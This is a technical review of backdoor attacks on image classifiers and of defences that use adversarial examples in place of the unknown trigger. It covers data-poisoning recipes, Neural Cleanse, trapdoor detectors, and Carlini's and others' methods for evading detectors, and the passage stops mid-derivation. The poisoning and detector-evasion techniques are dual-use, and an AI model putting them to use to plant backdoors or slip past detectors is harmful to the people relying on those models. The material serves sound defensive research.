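# Adversarial examples as substitutes for the trigger when removing a backdoor from a neural network

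## Backdoors, adversarial examples and what the defender has to work with

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into the model before it reaches its users. A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary pictures normally, but if a picture contains a certain change, called the trigger, it outputs a target class chosen by the attacker. The trigger may be a small sticker in one corner, a faint pattern over the whole image or a slight warping of the image. Many companies and researchers outsource training to cloud providers or download finished models, which gives outsiders the opportunity to plant a backdoor. A routine accuracy test will not expose it, because none of the test pictures contain the trigger.

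The owner of a suspect model can try to train the backdoor away. The obvious training material would be pictures that carry the trigger, paired with their correct labels, but only the attacker knows the trigger. Early defences tried to reconstruct it. Later work has tried using adversarial examples instead, which are images with a small computed change that makes a model misclassify them. A defender can produce these without knowing the trigger. The idea is based on experiments in which backdoored models classified their adversarial examples as the target class unusually often.

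### How poisoned training data plant a backdoor

The standard recipe comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. It is easiest to follow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes that most of the later experiments use. The training part holds 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose the attacker chooses a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger and "airplane" as the target class. The attacker picks 5,000 training images at random, pastes the square onto each, changes their labels to "airplane" and puts them back. In symbols, each poisoned image is

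$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,$$

where $x$ is the original image, $m$ is a mask equal to 1 on the nine pixels of the square and 0 elsewhere, $p$ holds the colours of the pattern, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Training then runs as usual, with the same architecture and the same loss function.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, explain why this attack works reliably. A frog image with the square and the label "airplane" differs from the other frog images in the training set only by the square, so the network can fit both labels only by using the square as evidence for "airplane". It still learns to recognise frogs from the rest of the data.

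Gu and colleagues tested backdoors on handwritten digits and traffic signs. One of their backdoored digit networks had an average error of 0.48% on ordinary images, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained network, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of images containing the trigger. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored sign detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

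The reference figures for CIFAR-10 come from *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022), in which Mu, Niu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data. With a BadNets patch, their model reached an accuracy (ACC) of 94.67% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. ACC is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, and ASR is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. Images that already belong to the target class must be excluded from the ASR, because otherwise even a benign model, one with no backdoor, would score about 10% on ten equally large classes.

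A defender wants ASR near zero and ACC almost unchanged. Strictly, the repaired model should also give the correct class for a triggered image, but a low ASR shows only that it rarely gives the attacker's class.

In the airplane example every triggered image goes to one class, so the attack is all-to-one. In an all-to-all attack each source class $y$ has its own target, usually the next class in the list, $y+1$. An all-to-all model must still identify the source class to output the next one. That probably explains why Mu and colleagues measured ASRs of 84% to 94% for their all-to-all models on CIFAR-10, compared with 99% to 100% for their all-to-one models.

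### Five attacks and two kinds of trigger

Five attacks recur throughout the experiments on this subject:

- BadNets pastes the same patch onto every image, as in the example above.
- Blend mixes the image with a second picture $k$, giving $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended in a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, and 115 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000 faces could give an ASR above 80%.
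- SIG, the attack of Barni and colleagues, adds faint stripes, $v(i,j) = \Delta \sin(2\pi j f/m)$, where $j$ is the pixel column, $m$ the image width, $f$ the number of waves and $\Delta$ their strength. The attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.
- The input-aware dynamic attack of Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image.
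- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced, bends the image slightly with a smooth warping field. People who had to tell altered images from originals erred on 28% of the WaNet set and on less than 8% of the sets for the other attacks in the comparison.

BadNets, Blend and SIG use fixed triggers, so the attacker adds the same pattern to every poisoned image or pastes it on. The input-aware attack uses input-dependent triggers, each meant to work only on the image it was made for. To achieve this, the attacker also trains the model on images that carry triggers made for other images, with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Tran report an ASR of 99.32% with matching triggers, while the model correctly classified 88.16% of the images with mismatched triggers.

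WaNet is a borderline case. The attacker applies the same warping field to every image, but because the field only moves existing pixels, the resulting change in pixel values differs from image to image. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, class WaNet as "dynamic", along with the input-aware attack. That grouping is right for a defender who looks for a pattern of pixels.

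### Adversarial examples

A backdoor requires tampering with the model. Adversarial examples exist for honestly trained models too. An untargeted adversarial example is an image $x + r$ whose perturbation $r$ solves

$$\max_{r}\; L\big(f(x+r;\theta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_p < \epsilon,\;\; x+r \in [0,1]^d.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the correct class, and $L$ is the loss, which is large when the model gives $y$ a low probability. The number $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation, and the last condition keeps all $d$ pixel values in the valid range. Size is measured by the $p$-norm, so the limit applies to each pixel separately when $p = \infty$ and to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation when $p = 2$.

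The usual way to solve this problem approximately is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss here. For the limit per pixel, one step is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{k};\theta),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The step moves every pixel by the same amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a pixel has brightness 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the limit on the change is 8 and the step size is 2, then its value after one step is 102 or 98. Four upward steps bring it to 108, and further upward steps have no effect.

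In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ and minimises $L(f(x+r;\theta),t)$, so each step goes down the gradient of the loss for $t$, whereas an untargeted attack goes up the gradient of the loss for $y$. A successful targeted attack always ends in the chosen class, so a defender who does not know the backdoor's target class would have to guess $t$ or try every class. An untargeted attack does not fix the final class, so the class it reaches depends on the model. For benign models, Mu and colleagues found that the wrong answers were spread about evenly over the other classes.

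An adversarial perturbation computed for one image generally fails on another, whereas a fixed trigger works on almost any image because the attacker trained the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues note, however, that researchers have found universal perturbations, which cause errors on many images.

### Plain fine-tuning

Defenders usually have the model, enough computing power to retrain it, and a small "clean set" of correctly labelled images without the trigger. Mu and colleagues use 5% of the training data as the clean set in their experiments, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The simplest defence is to continue ordinary training on the clean set and hope that the backdoor fades.

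On CIFAR-10 this brought ASR down to between 4% and 13%, but it also lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points for the three attacks with fixed triggers. Elsewhere the results were erratic. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder data set with 200 classes, plain fine-tuning cut the ASR of Blend from 99.70% to 1.02% but left BadNets at 99.26% and WaNet at 77.45%. This is unsurprising because none of the clean images contain the trigger, so training does not directly correct the model's response to it. Any loss of the backdoor is a side effect of the weights changing for other reasons.

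### Reconstructing the trigger with Neural Cleanse

A defender who had the trigger could correct the model directly. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore try to recover the trigger from the model, starting from the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class. Making a benign model classify images of every other class as "airplane" takes a large change to the images, but in a model backdoored with the 3 by 3 square, changing nine of the 1,024 pixels is enough. The smallest change that sends all images to the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger, and it should be far smaller than the corresponding change for any other class.

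Neural Cleanse looks for that change separately for each class $t$. It describes a candidate trigger by a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$, applied to an image as

$$A(x,m,\Delta) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta,$$

which is the BadNets formula with unknown contents. The search then amounts to

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} L\big(f(A(x,m,\Delta)),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1.$$

The sum runs over the clean images and is small when the pattern sends all of them to class $t$. The second term measures how much of the image the mask covers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Once every class has a candidate, an outlier test checks whether one class's mask is abnormally small. If so, the method treats that class as the target and its pattern as the trigger.

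The defender then removes the backdoor by unlearning. The defender stamps the recovered pattern on some of the clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on the stamped and unstamped images together. The model learns to classify a frog with the pattern as a frog, which weakens the link between the pattern and the airplane class. The recovered pattern does not have to look exactly like the attacker's, as long as the model responds to both in the same way.

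The following figures from Mu and colleagues are for all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives ACC / ASR in percent.

| Attack | Before defence | Plain fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.67 / 100.00 | 85.82 / 6.53 | 93.73 / 0.83 |
| Blend | 94.63 / 100.00 | 87.53 / 11.31 | 93.28 / 0.63 |
| SIG | 94.81 / 98.96 | 87.34 / 4.14 | 92.23 / 1.79 |
| Input-aware | 94.65 / 99.24 | 94.00 / 8.77 | 94.65 / 99.24 |
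| WaNet | 94.15 / 99.50 | 93.42 / 12.80 | 94.15 / 99.50 |

Neural Cleanse does very well against fixed triggers, with ASR below 2% and an accuracy loss of 0.9 to 2.6 points. It has no effect against the input-aware attack and WaNet, where both ASR (99.24% and 99.50%) and accuracy equal their starting values to the second decimal. Most likely the method found no trigger to unlearn and left both models as they were. Niu and colleagues simply mark these entries as failures.

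The search gives this result because it looks for one mask and one pattern that work on all images. The input-aware attack rules out such a pattern by design, since a trigger taken from one image should not work on another. A mask and a pattern also cannot express WaNet's trigger, because they can replace a pixel with a set colour but cannot shift the existing pixels slightly.

WaNet escapes detection partly because its attacker trains the network to evade it. In what Nguyen and Tran call the noise mode, some training images receive a randomly altered warp and keep their correct labels. Without this step, the network learned pixel-level traces of the warping, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor. Neural Cleanse also partly worked against WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet, where it cut the ASR from 99.92% to 34.21%.

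The search can also fail on fixed triggers. In the all-to-all experiments of Mu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse left the ASR of all five attacks, including BadNets, unchanged. BadNets puts the same patch on every image, but in these experiments the patch causes images from each class to be classified as a different neighbouring class, so the triggered images don't all end up in one class. To cover these cases, a defender needs training inputs that have the trigger's effect on the model but don't have to fit one pattern and one target class.

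### Three kinds of data shortage

Any such substitute has to be computed from something, and researchers mean quite different things when they write that a defender lacks data.

A defender may have only a few clean images. Their labels are trustworthy and they don't contain the trigger, so the main danger is that the model overfits to them and loses accuracy on other images. The usual 5% of the training data is a fairly generous amount, and a defender who downloads a model from the internet may have much less.

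The defender may instead have a partly poisoned set, perhaps a sample of the original training data, in which an unknown number of images carry the trigger and usually a false label. Niu and colleagues, for instance, gave their method 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, and about 500 of those 5,000 images were poisoned. Ordinary fine-tuning on such a set repeats the training that planted the backdoor. Adversarial examples made from the poisoned images can cause the same problem. If a frog image with the trigger is labeled "airplane", the target class, an untargeted attack pushes the image away from that class, and training on the result with its false label teaches the network the wrong answer again. The SIG attack uses correct labels, so checking labels by eye would not find its poisoned images. When Mu and colleagues describe their method as working without a clean extra dataset, they mean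 that the defender can still use the poisoned training data.

Defense is hardest when the defender has only the model and no data. Providers often withhold training data, for example because it contains personal information. Both the Neural Cleanse search and the untargeted attack start from real images, and the untargeted attack also needs their correct labels. Without data, the defender must first generate artificial images or use unrelated ones, and it is an open question whether perturbations computed on them resemble the trigger's effect on the images the model was built to classify.

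## Where adversarial examples of a backdoored model land

Adversarial examples can stand in for triggered images only if the two affect a backdoored model similarly. Mu and colleagues first ran an untargeted attack on 10,000 random CIFAR-10 images and counted the labels that each model gave to the resulting adversarial examples. They tested a benign model and models backdoored with WaNet, with each of the ten classes in turn as the backdoor's target.

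The benign model's wrong answers were spread about evenly across the classes, which gives each class about 10%. The backdoored models classified more than 40% of their adversarial examples as the target class, although the attack used no information about the backdoor. The highest possible share is about 90%, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class and a successful untargeted attack moves them out of it.

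### Reading the label matrix

Mu and colleagues arranged the counts in a matrix. Each row is a separate model whose backdoor targets the class with that row's number, and each column is a predicted label. Each cell gives the share of that model's adversarial examples that received that label. If the backdoor had no effect on adversarial examples, all ten rows would look much alike. If it shifts their predicted labels towards the target class, the largest number in each row is on the diagonal, where the two match.

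The paper's supplement gives the full numbers for two more experiments, and the effect is weaker in both. In the first, Mu and colleagues used WaNet on ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. When class 0 was the target, 41% of the adversarial examples received label 0, 12% label 5 and 2% label 1. In the second, they used Blend on CIFAR-10, with a picture of a dog as the blended image. The table gives each class's share of the adversarial examples when it was the target, followed by the range of its shares in the nine models with a different target.

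| Class | WaNet, ImageNet: as target | WaNet, ImageNet: otherwise | Blend, CIFAR-10: as target | Blend, CIFAR-10: otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 7–9% | 30% | 7–10% |
| 1 | 29% | 1–3% | 25% | 4–5% |
| 2 | 34% | 5–7% | 30% | 9–12% |
| 3 | 36% | 2–4% | 32% | 10–12% |
| 4 | 44% | 6–8% | 30% | 8–11% |
| 5 | 48% | 10–12% | 29% | 7–9% |
| 6 | 42% | 5–9% | 27% | 6–7% |
| 7 | 38% | 5–7% | 25% | 4–6% |
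| 8 | 51% | 8–10% | 29% | 7–9% |
| 9 | 48% | 6–10% | 29% | 7–9% |

The target class had the highest value in every row of both matrices. The gap between WaNet and Blend is harder to interpret because the data sets differ and Mu and colleagues chose the adversarial attack's settings separately for each backdoor.

They found the same diagonal on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, and in all-to-all models. In an all-to-all model with the usual target $y+1$, every class is the target of exactly one other class. The total number of adversarial examples landing in each class would then be flat even if they all followed the backdoor, so a defender has to count separately for each source class.

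Niu and colleagues later varied the adversarial attack, limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation in some runs and the change per pixel in others. They used PGD and also the C&W attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. They report the same pattern in every case but give no percentages. A search for the smallest perturbation should end in the nearest wrong class, so if the C&W examples do collect in the target class, the backdoor has made the target the nearest wrong class for many images.

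### Are a benign model's errors evenly spread?

The comparison with 10% assumes that a benign model's adversarial examples are spread evenly across the wrong classes. Mu and colleagues say that they are, and Niu and colleagues repeat the claim, but the supplement gives reason to doubt it. On the ImageNet classes, class 5 received 10% to 12% of the adversarial examples whenever another class was the target, while class 1 received only 1% to 3%. In the CIFAR-10 matrix, class 3 ("cat" in the usual numbering) received 10% to 12% when it was not the target, while class 1 ("automobile") received 4% or 5%.

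All twenty models have a backdoor, so the matrices don't measure a benign model directly. But the same classes come out high or low whichever target the attacker chose, which suggests that the preference for certain classes comes from the pictures and the architecture. A model probably misclassifies a perturbed photograph of a dog or a deer as a cat more easily than as a car.

The true baseline can be roughly estimated by assuming that a benign model would divide its errors in the same proportions as the non-target columns, averaged over the nine models and scaled up to total 100%. On the ImageNet classes, the shares would range from about 3% for class 1 to about 16% for class 5. On CIFAR-10, they would range from about 6% for automobiles to about 14% for cats, with airplanes near 11%.

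The finding holds after this correction. The lowest target share is 29% on the ImageNet classes and 25% on CIFAR-10, well above the highest estimated baseline for either data set. The best baseline for a class is its own share when it is not the target, and some of the effects look larger against that baseline than against 10%. On ImageNet, class 1 rises from about 2% in the other nine models to 29% when it is the target, and class 5 rises from about 11% to 48%. The uneven baseline matters much more when the skew is small, as in several of the later experiments.

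### Repetitions with mixed results

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports a similar count, made before the one by Mu and colleagues. The count covered the whole test set and used ten steps of PGD with a per-pixel limit. The adversarial examples of CIFAR-10 models backdoored through poisoned data were more likely to land on the target class. The paper contrasts these models with "handcrafted" ones, in which the attacker plants the backdoor by editing the weights directly instead of poisoning training data.

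Two papers from 2026 repeat the count under other conditions. Mu and colleagues used only convolutional networks, while *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) tested vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence. Its models came from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, and the target was always class 0. The attack was five steps of PGD, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range.

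The SSBA backdoor hides a different faint pattern in each image, BPP reduces the number of colour levels, and TrojanNN pastes on a patch that the attacker computes from a model. The following figures are the shares of adversarial examples that land on the target class, based on the paper's counts for models with 10% of their training data poisoned. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, so an even spread would put 1% of the examples in each.

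| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 19.6% | 7.6% |
| Blend | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| WaNet | 37.6% | 4.0% |
| SSBA | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| BPP | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| TrojanNN | 17.8% | 0.7% |

The CIFAR-10 results point in the same direction as those of Mu and colleagues, and the WaNet result is also close in size. For the other five attacks, the share is between 16% and 21%. That is above the 11% estimated for airplanes, but the estimate comes from a different architecture, and a skew of this size could partly reflect a bias the model would have without the backdoor. The strength of the backdoor may also matter. When only 1% of the training data was poisoned, some of the attacks in the study had an ASR of only 40% to 70%, and the share for WaNet fell to 11.4%.

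On CIFAR-100 the pattern mostly disappears. Blend, SSBA and TrojanNN fall below the 1% that an even split across classes would give. BadNets and WaNet exceed it, but Karayalçin and colleagues note that other classes received similar percentages in those models. They conclude that the effect is largely limited to data sets with few classes. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, though, because their figures also show 41.5% for BPP on CIFAR-100 and about 70% for SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

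In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found no preference for the target class. They attacked backdoored CIFAR-10 models with 20 steps of untargeted PGD and a limit of 8/255. The target class was among the least frequent wrong answers, at only 1.03% for WaNet. PGD aimed at the target class with the same limit still succeeded on 99.07% of images for WaNet and 98.18% for BadNets, but on only 22.34% for the input-aware attack.

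Their explanation is that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest boundary between two classes, and that the backdoor's region is not near most images. This conflicts with the C&W result of Niu and colleagues. It also describes PGD loosely, since PGD can continue past the first boundary and move from one wrong class into another.

Differences between the models may account for part of the disagreement. Abad and colleagues started from networks trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them for at most 20 epochs. Their CIFAR-10 models had an accuracy of about 79%, compared with more than 94% for those of Mu and colleagues, and their WaNet backdoor had an ASR of only 60.29%, compared with 99.50%. If a model has barely learned the trigger, an adversarial attack has little backdoor behaviour to exploit. But Abad and colleagues' BadNets backdoor had an ASR of 97.30%, and they report no bias towards the target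 with any of the trigger types they compared, so weak backdoors can't fully explain the disagreement.

The way the perturbation is measured is also unlikely to be the cause, because the skew appeared with a per-pixel limit in both the 2021 experiment and the work of Niu and colleagues. The obvious next test is to run the same attack on both sets of models. For now, the skew is well supported for strongly backdoored CIFAR-10 models but unreliable for other models.

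### Same label, similar features, same neurons

Mu and colleagues claim that the model gives adversarial examples and triggered images the same label, that it computes similar features for them, and that both activate the same neurons. The label counts support only the first claim, because two images can receive the same label for different reasons. For example, the model can label both a photograph of an airplane and a photograph of a frog with a white square in the corner as "airplane".

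For the second claim, Mu and colleagues compared features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer turns them into class scores. Let $\varphi$ stand for these features, $\tilde{x}$ for an adversarial example made with the benign model, $\tilde{x}'$ for one made with the backdoored model, and $x^t$ for the triggered image. The two distances are

$$D_{\text{benign}} = \|\varphi(\tilde{x}) - \varphi(x^t)\|_2, \qquad D_{\text{infected}} = \|\varphi(\tilde{x}') - \varphi(x^t)\|_2.$$

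The second distance was clearly smaller across 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For WaNet it was 15.85, compared with 48.13 for the benign model's adversarial examples. The difference was smaller for the input-aware attack, at 28.66 compared with 40.42.

Niu and colleagues also report a benign distance, but they define it differently, as

$$D_{\text{benign}} = \|\varphi(\tilde{x}') - \varphi(\tilde{x})\|_2.$$

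This is the distance between the two adversarial examples and no longer involves the triggered image. The earlier comparison shows which adversarial example is closer to the triggered image, while the later one shows whether the backdoored model's adversarial example is closer to the triggered image or to the benign model's adversarial example. The numbers are also on a different scale, so only the two columns from the same paper are comparable.

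| Attack | Mu and colleagues: $\tilde{x}$ to $x^t$ | Mu and colleagues: $\tilde{x}'$ to $x^t$ | Niu and colleagues: $\tilde{x}'$ to $\tilde{x}$ | Niu and colleagues: $\tilde{x}'$ to $x^t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 135.91 | 78.18 | 1.86 | 0.93 |
| Blend | 124.22 | 75.09 | 1.60 | 0.82 |
| Input-aware | 40.42 | 28.66 | 1.64 | 0.75 |
| WaNet | 48.13 | 15.85 | 2.64 | 0.90 |

For BadNets, Niu and colleagues measured distances of 2.09 and 0.97. On GTSRB, the distance to the triggered image was again always the smaller of the two, but the gap varied widely, from 1.10 against 0.22 for Blend to 1.18 against 0.87 for BadNets.

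These distances add less evidence to the label counts than they seem to. The final layer computes the label from these same features, so images with the same label tend to have similar features whatever the cause. The backdoored model assigns a large share of its adversarial examples and nearly all triggered images to the target class, which alone would bring the two groups closer together. A stricter test would compare the adversarial examples with ordinary images of the target class. If they were no closer to triggered frogs than to real airplanes, the resemblance would have little to do with the trigger. Mu and colleagues also plotted the features in two dimensions, but the adversarial examples, triggered images and ordinary target-class images all lie together there, so the plot doesn't show whether the resemblance comes from the trigger or only from the shared label.

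Mu and colleagues infer the third claim, that adversarial and triggered images activate the same subset of neurons, from the feature distances. They did not compare the neurons one by one. They speculate that poisoned training creates "backdoor neurons" that respond to the trigger, and that an adversarial attack tends to activate them because doing so is an easy way to change the model's answer. A theorem for linear models supports the idea, but it doesn't establish what happens inside a deep network.

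Karayalçin and colleagues came closer to a test because they examined the layers in between. They knew the trigger, so they could compute a "backdoor direction" for each layer by averaging the difference between the model's activations for an image with the trigger and for the same image without it. To check that the direction mattered, they removed it from the weights. Across 33 models, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

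They then measured whether adversarial perturbations move the activations in the same direction as the trigger does, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In layer 7 of the CIFAR-100 models with 10% poisoning, the average for WaNet was 0.72 among adversarial examples that the model assigned to the target class and −0.18 among the rest. For BPP the averages were 0.84 and 0.21. For BadNets both were 0.08, and the two groups separated clearly only near the output, where the label could explain the difference.

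So a BadNets model can assign an adversarial example to the target class without processing it like a triggered image. Karayalçin and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A perturbation of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel can imitate slight warping or a small colour shift, but not a white square. The evidence for WaNet is also weaker on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the average in the same layer was only 0.21 for examples that reached the target, with a standard deviation of 0.49, so many of them did not follow the backdoor direction.

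Karayalçin and colleagues also ran the attacks on triggered images, where the perturbation has to move the image out of the target class. On CIFAR-100, roughly 19% to 48% of these images returned to their original class, depending on the attack and the poisoning rate, compared with about 1% if they had spread evenly across the classes. In the later layers, the perturbations pointed against the backdoor direction for every attack. An adversarial perturbation can evidently cancel a trigger's internal effect even where it does not reproduce that effect on a clean image.

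### Judging a suspect model by its label count

The label count seems useful as a test for backdoors because it needs only the model and some labelled images, and it would identify the target class without searching for the trigger. On a ten-class problem such as CIFAR-10, a class that collects 40% of the adversarial examples is highly suspicious, since the natural preferences estimated above reach only about 16%.

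A class with 15% or 20% of the adversarial examples is much weaker evidence. Most of the backdoored CIFAR-10 transformers fall in that range, and a benign model might too. To tell them apart, a defender would need counts from benign models with the same architecture and training data, attacked with the same settings. Someone who has downloaded a single model usually doesn't have these. The problem is worse with 100 classes, because in several of the backdoored models other classes received as many adversarial examples as the target did.

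A flat count across classes also doesn't show that a model has no backdoor, and Abad and colleagues warn against that conclusion. The backdoor in their BadNets model worked 97% of the time, yet the target class had no excess of adversarial examples. An all-to-all backdoor would leave the total count flat, and an attacker who edits the weights by hand may avoid the skew altogether.

Unlike a defender trying to detect a backdoor, one who removes it by retraining on adversarial examples does not need to identify the target class, because each image is given its correct label. However, enough of the examples must affect the model as the trigger does. This is uncertain even in the favourable experiments. In 19 of the 20 models in the supplement of Mu and colleagues, the model classified more than half of the adversarial examples as something other than the target class.

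## Why a planted trigger attracts adversarial perturbations

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) built a defence on the same effect, three years before Mu and colleagues released their label counts. They planted backdoors in their own models as bait for adversarial attacks. An attacker who searches for a small change that makes the network label a frog image as "airplane" should find something close to the planted pattern. The model's owner knows how the network responds to that pattern and can recognise the attack.

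Shan and colleagues called these backdoors trapdoors. They wanted to catch adversarial examples, not remove backdoors, which is why Mu and colleagues describe the work as quite different from their own. But both projects depend on perturbations resembling the trigger despite being computed without knowledge of it.

### Backdoors planted as bait

To protect one label $t$, the owner picks a faint pattern. In the simplest experiments it was a 6 by 6 square of random noise in the bottom right corner, mixed into the image at 10% strength. In the formulas below, $x+\Delta$ is an image with this pattern. The owner then trains the model to do two things at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance:

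$$\min_\theta\; L\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big) + \lambda\, L\big(f(x+\Delta;\theta),\,t\big).$$

The first term trains the network to classify ordinary images correctly, and the second trains it to assign the label $t$ to any image with the pattern. After training, the network assigned $t$ to more than 97% of images with the pattern.

The owner next averages the features of many images that carry the pattern to get the trapdoor's signature, $S = \mathbb{E}\,[\varphi(x+\Delta)]$. For each new input, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the input's features and the signature, and raises an alarm if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Shan and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean images caused a false alarm.

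They tested six attacks, including PGD and C&W, on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and face photographs of 1,283 people. With one protected label, the detector caught at least 93.8% of the adversarial examples in every combination of attack and data set. With a separate trapdoor for every label, it caught at least 94.0%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.04%. On CIFAR-10, this second version caught all PGD examples and 94.0% of the C&W examples. Detection stayed between 97% and 100% as C&W's confidence setting, which pushes examples further into the wrong class, rose from 0 to 100.

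The version with a trapdoor for every label adds a comparison missing from the feature distances of Mu and colleagues. Its detector compares each input with the trapdoor signature for the label the model gave it. It therefore checks real photographs of airplanes against the airplane signature, and it still raises few false alarms. This suggests that the adversarial examples resembled trapdoored images more than ordinary images of the same class did, so the shared label can't be the whole reason for the similarity.

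Planting a trapdoor also changed which perturbations worked. Shan and colleagues computed adversarial examples on the original clean model, and at most 3% of them succeeded on the trapdoored model. They then used the known pattern to make a trapdoored model unlearn the trapdoor. At most 6.7% of adversarial examples computed on this repaired model succeeded on the trapdoored one. The trapdoored model should have responded to these perturbations if they had contained anything close to the planted pattern, so an attack apparently produces the pattern only when the model it runs on has learned the trapdoor.

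Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for removing a backdoor. The experiment tested only targeted attacks, all aimed at a protected label. The pattern was also faint. Mixing in noise at 10% strength changes a pixel by at most about 25 of the 255 brightness levels, while a BadNets patch can turn a black pixel white.

The paper also includes a theorem that if an adversarial example's features are very similar to those of a trapdoored image, the attack succeeds about as reliably as the trapdoor does. The theorem assumes this similarity, so it doesn't explain why the trapdoor attracts attacks. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not prove that attackers will always follow the trapdoor, and they rely on their experiments for that.

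### Attacks that avoid the trapdoor

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, broke the basic version of the defence in two and a half hours. His attack looks for a perturbation that causes a misclassification and also keeps the features away from the signature. The simplest way to combine the two aims is a weighted sum:

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le 8/255}\; L\big(f(x+r),\,y\big) - \lambda\cos\big(\varphi(x+r),\,S\big).$$

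Carlini measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Earlier attacks had left the AUC at 0.97 or higher, and the weighted sum lowered it to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

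A fixed weight can waste effort on one aim when only the other still needs work. Carlini's improved attack therefore alternates. While the image is misclassified, each step lowers its similarity to the signature. If the model returns to the correct class, the next step raises the loss again, but without undoing the progress against the detector. To achieve this, the attack takes the gradient $g_x$ of the loss and removes the part that lies along the detector's gradient $g_d$:

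$$g_x - \frac{g_x\cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\,g_d.$$

This reduced the AUC to 0.02, so the detector almost always scored the adversarial examples as less suspicious than clean images. At a threshold that flagged 10% of clean images, it flagged none of the adversarial examples.

The attack also works without knowledge of the signature. Carlini estimated the signature by running an ordinary adversarial attack on many images and averaging the resulting features. This estimate is good enough only because ordinary adversarial examples gather around the trapdoor. His break is therefore evidence that the trapdoor attracts adversarial perturbations, although it also proves that an attack can avoid the trapdoor.

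Shan and colleagues responded by computing the signature from a random 5% of the neurons, which the defender could keep changing. On handwritten digits, this cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the trapdoor from nearly 90% to about 40%. But Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) developed the alternating method into a general attack in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, and used it on a trapdoored CIFAR-10 model with randomised signatures. At a false positive rate of 5%, essentially all their targeted attempts succeeded, while Shan and colleagues had originally reported a 2% success rate for attacks on the defence.

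Carlini's attack doesn't directly undermine the use of adversarial examples as trigger substitutes, because a defender who wants examples that resemble the trigger has no reason to avoid it. But the attack shows that adversarial examples far from the trapdoor exist within the same size limit. Ordinary attacks reached the trapdoor because it was the easiest way to get the wrong class. In another model, or with a different kind of attack, another way may be easier.

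### A linear model of the attraction

Mu and colleagues try to derive the attraction mathematically for a linear classifier, which is simple enough that they can follow the trigger's effect on the weight vector $w_j$ of each class $j$. The classifier gives class $j$ the score $\langle w_j, x\rangle$, a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the softmax function turns the $K$ scores into probabilities.

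They assume that all clean training images have length 1 and lie in a subspace of the space of possible images. The trigger is a fixed pattern $P$ that the attacker adds to an image, giving $x+P$, and it is orthogonal to the subspace. No clean image then contains any of the trigger, so $\langle P, x\rangle = 0$ for all of them. The attacker adds $P$ to $\ell$ images that already belong to the target class $t$, as in the SIG attack, and trains the weights $W=(w_1,\dots,w_K)$ by minimising

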